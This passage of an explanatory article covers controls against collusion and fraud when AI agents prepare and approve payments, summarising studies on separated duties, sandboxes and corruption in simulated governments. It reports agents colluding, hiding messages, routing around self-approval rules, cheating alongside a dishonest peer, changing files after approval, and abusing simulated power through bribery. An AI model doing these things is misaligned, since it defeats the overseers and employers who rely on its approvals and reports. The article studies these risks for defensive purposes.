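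*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes rotating the agents as well. An organisation could regularly change an agent's model version, the agents it works with, and the people or agents that oversee it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the proposal. A new model version won't help if it inherits the old instructions, and a new partner may make little difference if it runs on the same model as the last one.

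Idowu and colleagues also point out that people can copy, modify or reset agents at almost no cost. An employer can therefore replace a suspect agent in minutes without losing expertise, which is what makes rotating people expensive. But a dishonest operator can relaunch a banned agent with small changes and a clean record.

### The price of a second approval

Separation of duties deters fraud by making the organiser need an accomplice, which adds to the cost. In the illustrative fraud, it added $72,500. If one manager directs both the AI agent that prepares payments and the one that approves them, that added cost falls to almost nothing. The records still show two agents completing two steps, even though only one person made the decision.

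AI agents can get around the rule against approving their own requests by routing requests through each other, according to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026).

Using two agents is also less protective than it looks if they share a model. Suppose that 5% of false invoices exploit a flaw that fools every copy of the model, and that each copy independently misses 5% of the rest. One agent then misses 9.75% of false invoices. Adding a second copy reduces this to 5.2%, and a third only to 5.0%:

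0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.052

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.050

Adding more copies won't help the firm catch the 5% of cases that fool all of them. An agent may also follow a bad example. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated far more often alongside a dishonest peer.

Agents can also collude without anyone telling them to. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and research showing that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Neither example involved approving payments, so it is unknown how often agents would collude in an accounts department.

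The paper suggests using models from different developers, limiting what agents can say to each other, and keeping the team that tunes the agents away from the settings that detect collusion. It also adapts the leniency that competition authorities offer to the first member of a cartel to confess. An agent that reported its partner would escape the penalty for collusion, which might be a lower reward in training or the loss of some tools. In one simulation, collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But those programs were learning from their rewards during the simulation, and a penalty may have little effect on an office agent that doesn't learn while it works.

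Using different models reduces shared faults, but it doesn't help if the same manager writes both agents' instructions. Limiting communication between agents also makes it harder for them to cooperate on honest work.

### A test of separated duties

Jing's September 2026 study measures how well separated duties can restrain an agent that is trying to do damage. It first tested whether an instruction alone would be enough, by telling three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Out of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 let through 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59.

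Those counts treat a request for approval as permission, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for approval in about a third of its decisions. An independent approver might have stopped some of those attacks, so the result is better evidence of the danger of self-approval than of how the models would behave under supervision.

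Jing then divided the work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a gate allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The gate is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so an agent's arguments can't change its decisions, though a disguised command may still get past it. The last version adds a *sandbox*, which uses the operating system to limit what the agent can change.

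| Controls | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that check the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separation of duties still let through almost a third of the attacks. Much of the remaining improvement came from the sandbox, which makes some actions impossible no matter who approves them. The sandbox also caused all six refusals among the 54 harmless tasks. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox blocked, so better settings might recover some of the lost usefulness.

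The tests also showed that, in an early version, an agent could get a file approved and then change its contents before running it. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents, and also made each approval valid only once. Payments need the same protection, or an agent could change the account number after a manager approves the invoice.

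The study used one Windows computer, and the 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could test it succeeded. That is almost the same rate, but they weren't the five the simulation had predicted. The study didn't test colluding agents. It also didn't test whether an agent could persuade a human approver to grant it wider access, a risk Jing acknowledges.

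### Corruption in simulated governments

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, March 2026) studied what agents do when they hold power over each other. In its simulations, each agent played a government institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, under one of three simplified political systems that don't represent real countries. The system labelled communist concentrates executive power, the socialist one has an elected parliament and a planning commission, and the federal one separates the branches of government.

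Another model then searched 28,112 transcript sections for abuses of power. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of runs with at least one clear abuse, and the second is the share with severe corruption, such as serious bribery or fraud. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
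|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% / 50% | 30% / 10% | 75% / 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% / 10% | 10% / 0% | 80% / 40% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% / 60% | 70% / 30% | 90% / 50% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% / 70% | 100% / 80% | 90% / 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% / 80% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of a government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails nearly every time. The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this conclusion. Each model's results varied more between systems of government than the two models' results differed within any one system.

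But the results don't show that dividing power makes agents behave better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abused its power in eight of ten runs under the federal system, which has the most formal checks and balances, and in four of ten under the communist one. With so few runs, that gap could be due to chance. The federal system also had more agents that might misbehave at least once, with 28 compared with 21 in the communist system and 23 in the socialist one.

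Light safeguards, such as a charter that bans bribes and collusion, helped in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe corruption. The models in Jing's study also let most attacks through despite a written rule. Both results suggest that an organisation needs controls that agents can't ignore.

### The person who approves

Separation of duties still makes collusion harder if approval requires a second person with their own login and a reason to check, because an AI agent can't give an insider that person's authority to approve.

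Requiring a second person doesn't always prevent corruption. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) tested the "four eyes principle", the rule that two people must make a decision together, in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when receiving them. People who decide together may find it easier to justify taking a bribe. It may be safer to have the second person decide separately and have nothing to gain from approving a payment.

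An approver who accepts every request without checking it is no safeguard either. Agents make this more likely because they can prepare far more requests than a person can read. Checking 1,000 payments a day for 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. Spending five seconds on each would reduce the total to 83 minutes but leave the approver barely enough time to open each invoice.

The illustrative fraud shows how careful an approver has to be. Suppose that an organiser working alone gets nothing and pays the $150,000 penalty if the approver catches the false payment, but otherwise expects the usual $62,500. If c is the chance that the approver catches it, the organiser breaks even when

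(1 − c) × 62,500 = c × 150,000

which gives a c of about 29%. An approver who spots three false payments in ten is therefore enough to deter this fraud, as long as the employer punishes the people it catches.

Employers could measure c by occasionally adding a false invoice and seeing whether the approver stops it. They could also reserve human approval for large or unusual payments, so that the approver has time to compare the invoice with the delivery record instead of reading an agent's summary. In Jing's design, an unanswered request counts as a refusal when it expires, so an agent gains nothing by asking when the approver is busy. Approvers also need a personal reason to check payments carefully, such as pay that depends partly on what later checks find.

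Busy approvers may be tempted to have their own AI agent approve payments. If that agent runs on the same model as the agent that prepared the payment, both may miss the same false invoices. If it uses the approver's login, the records will show that a second person approved the payment, even though that person never saw it.
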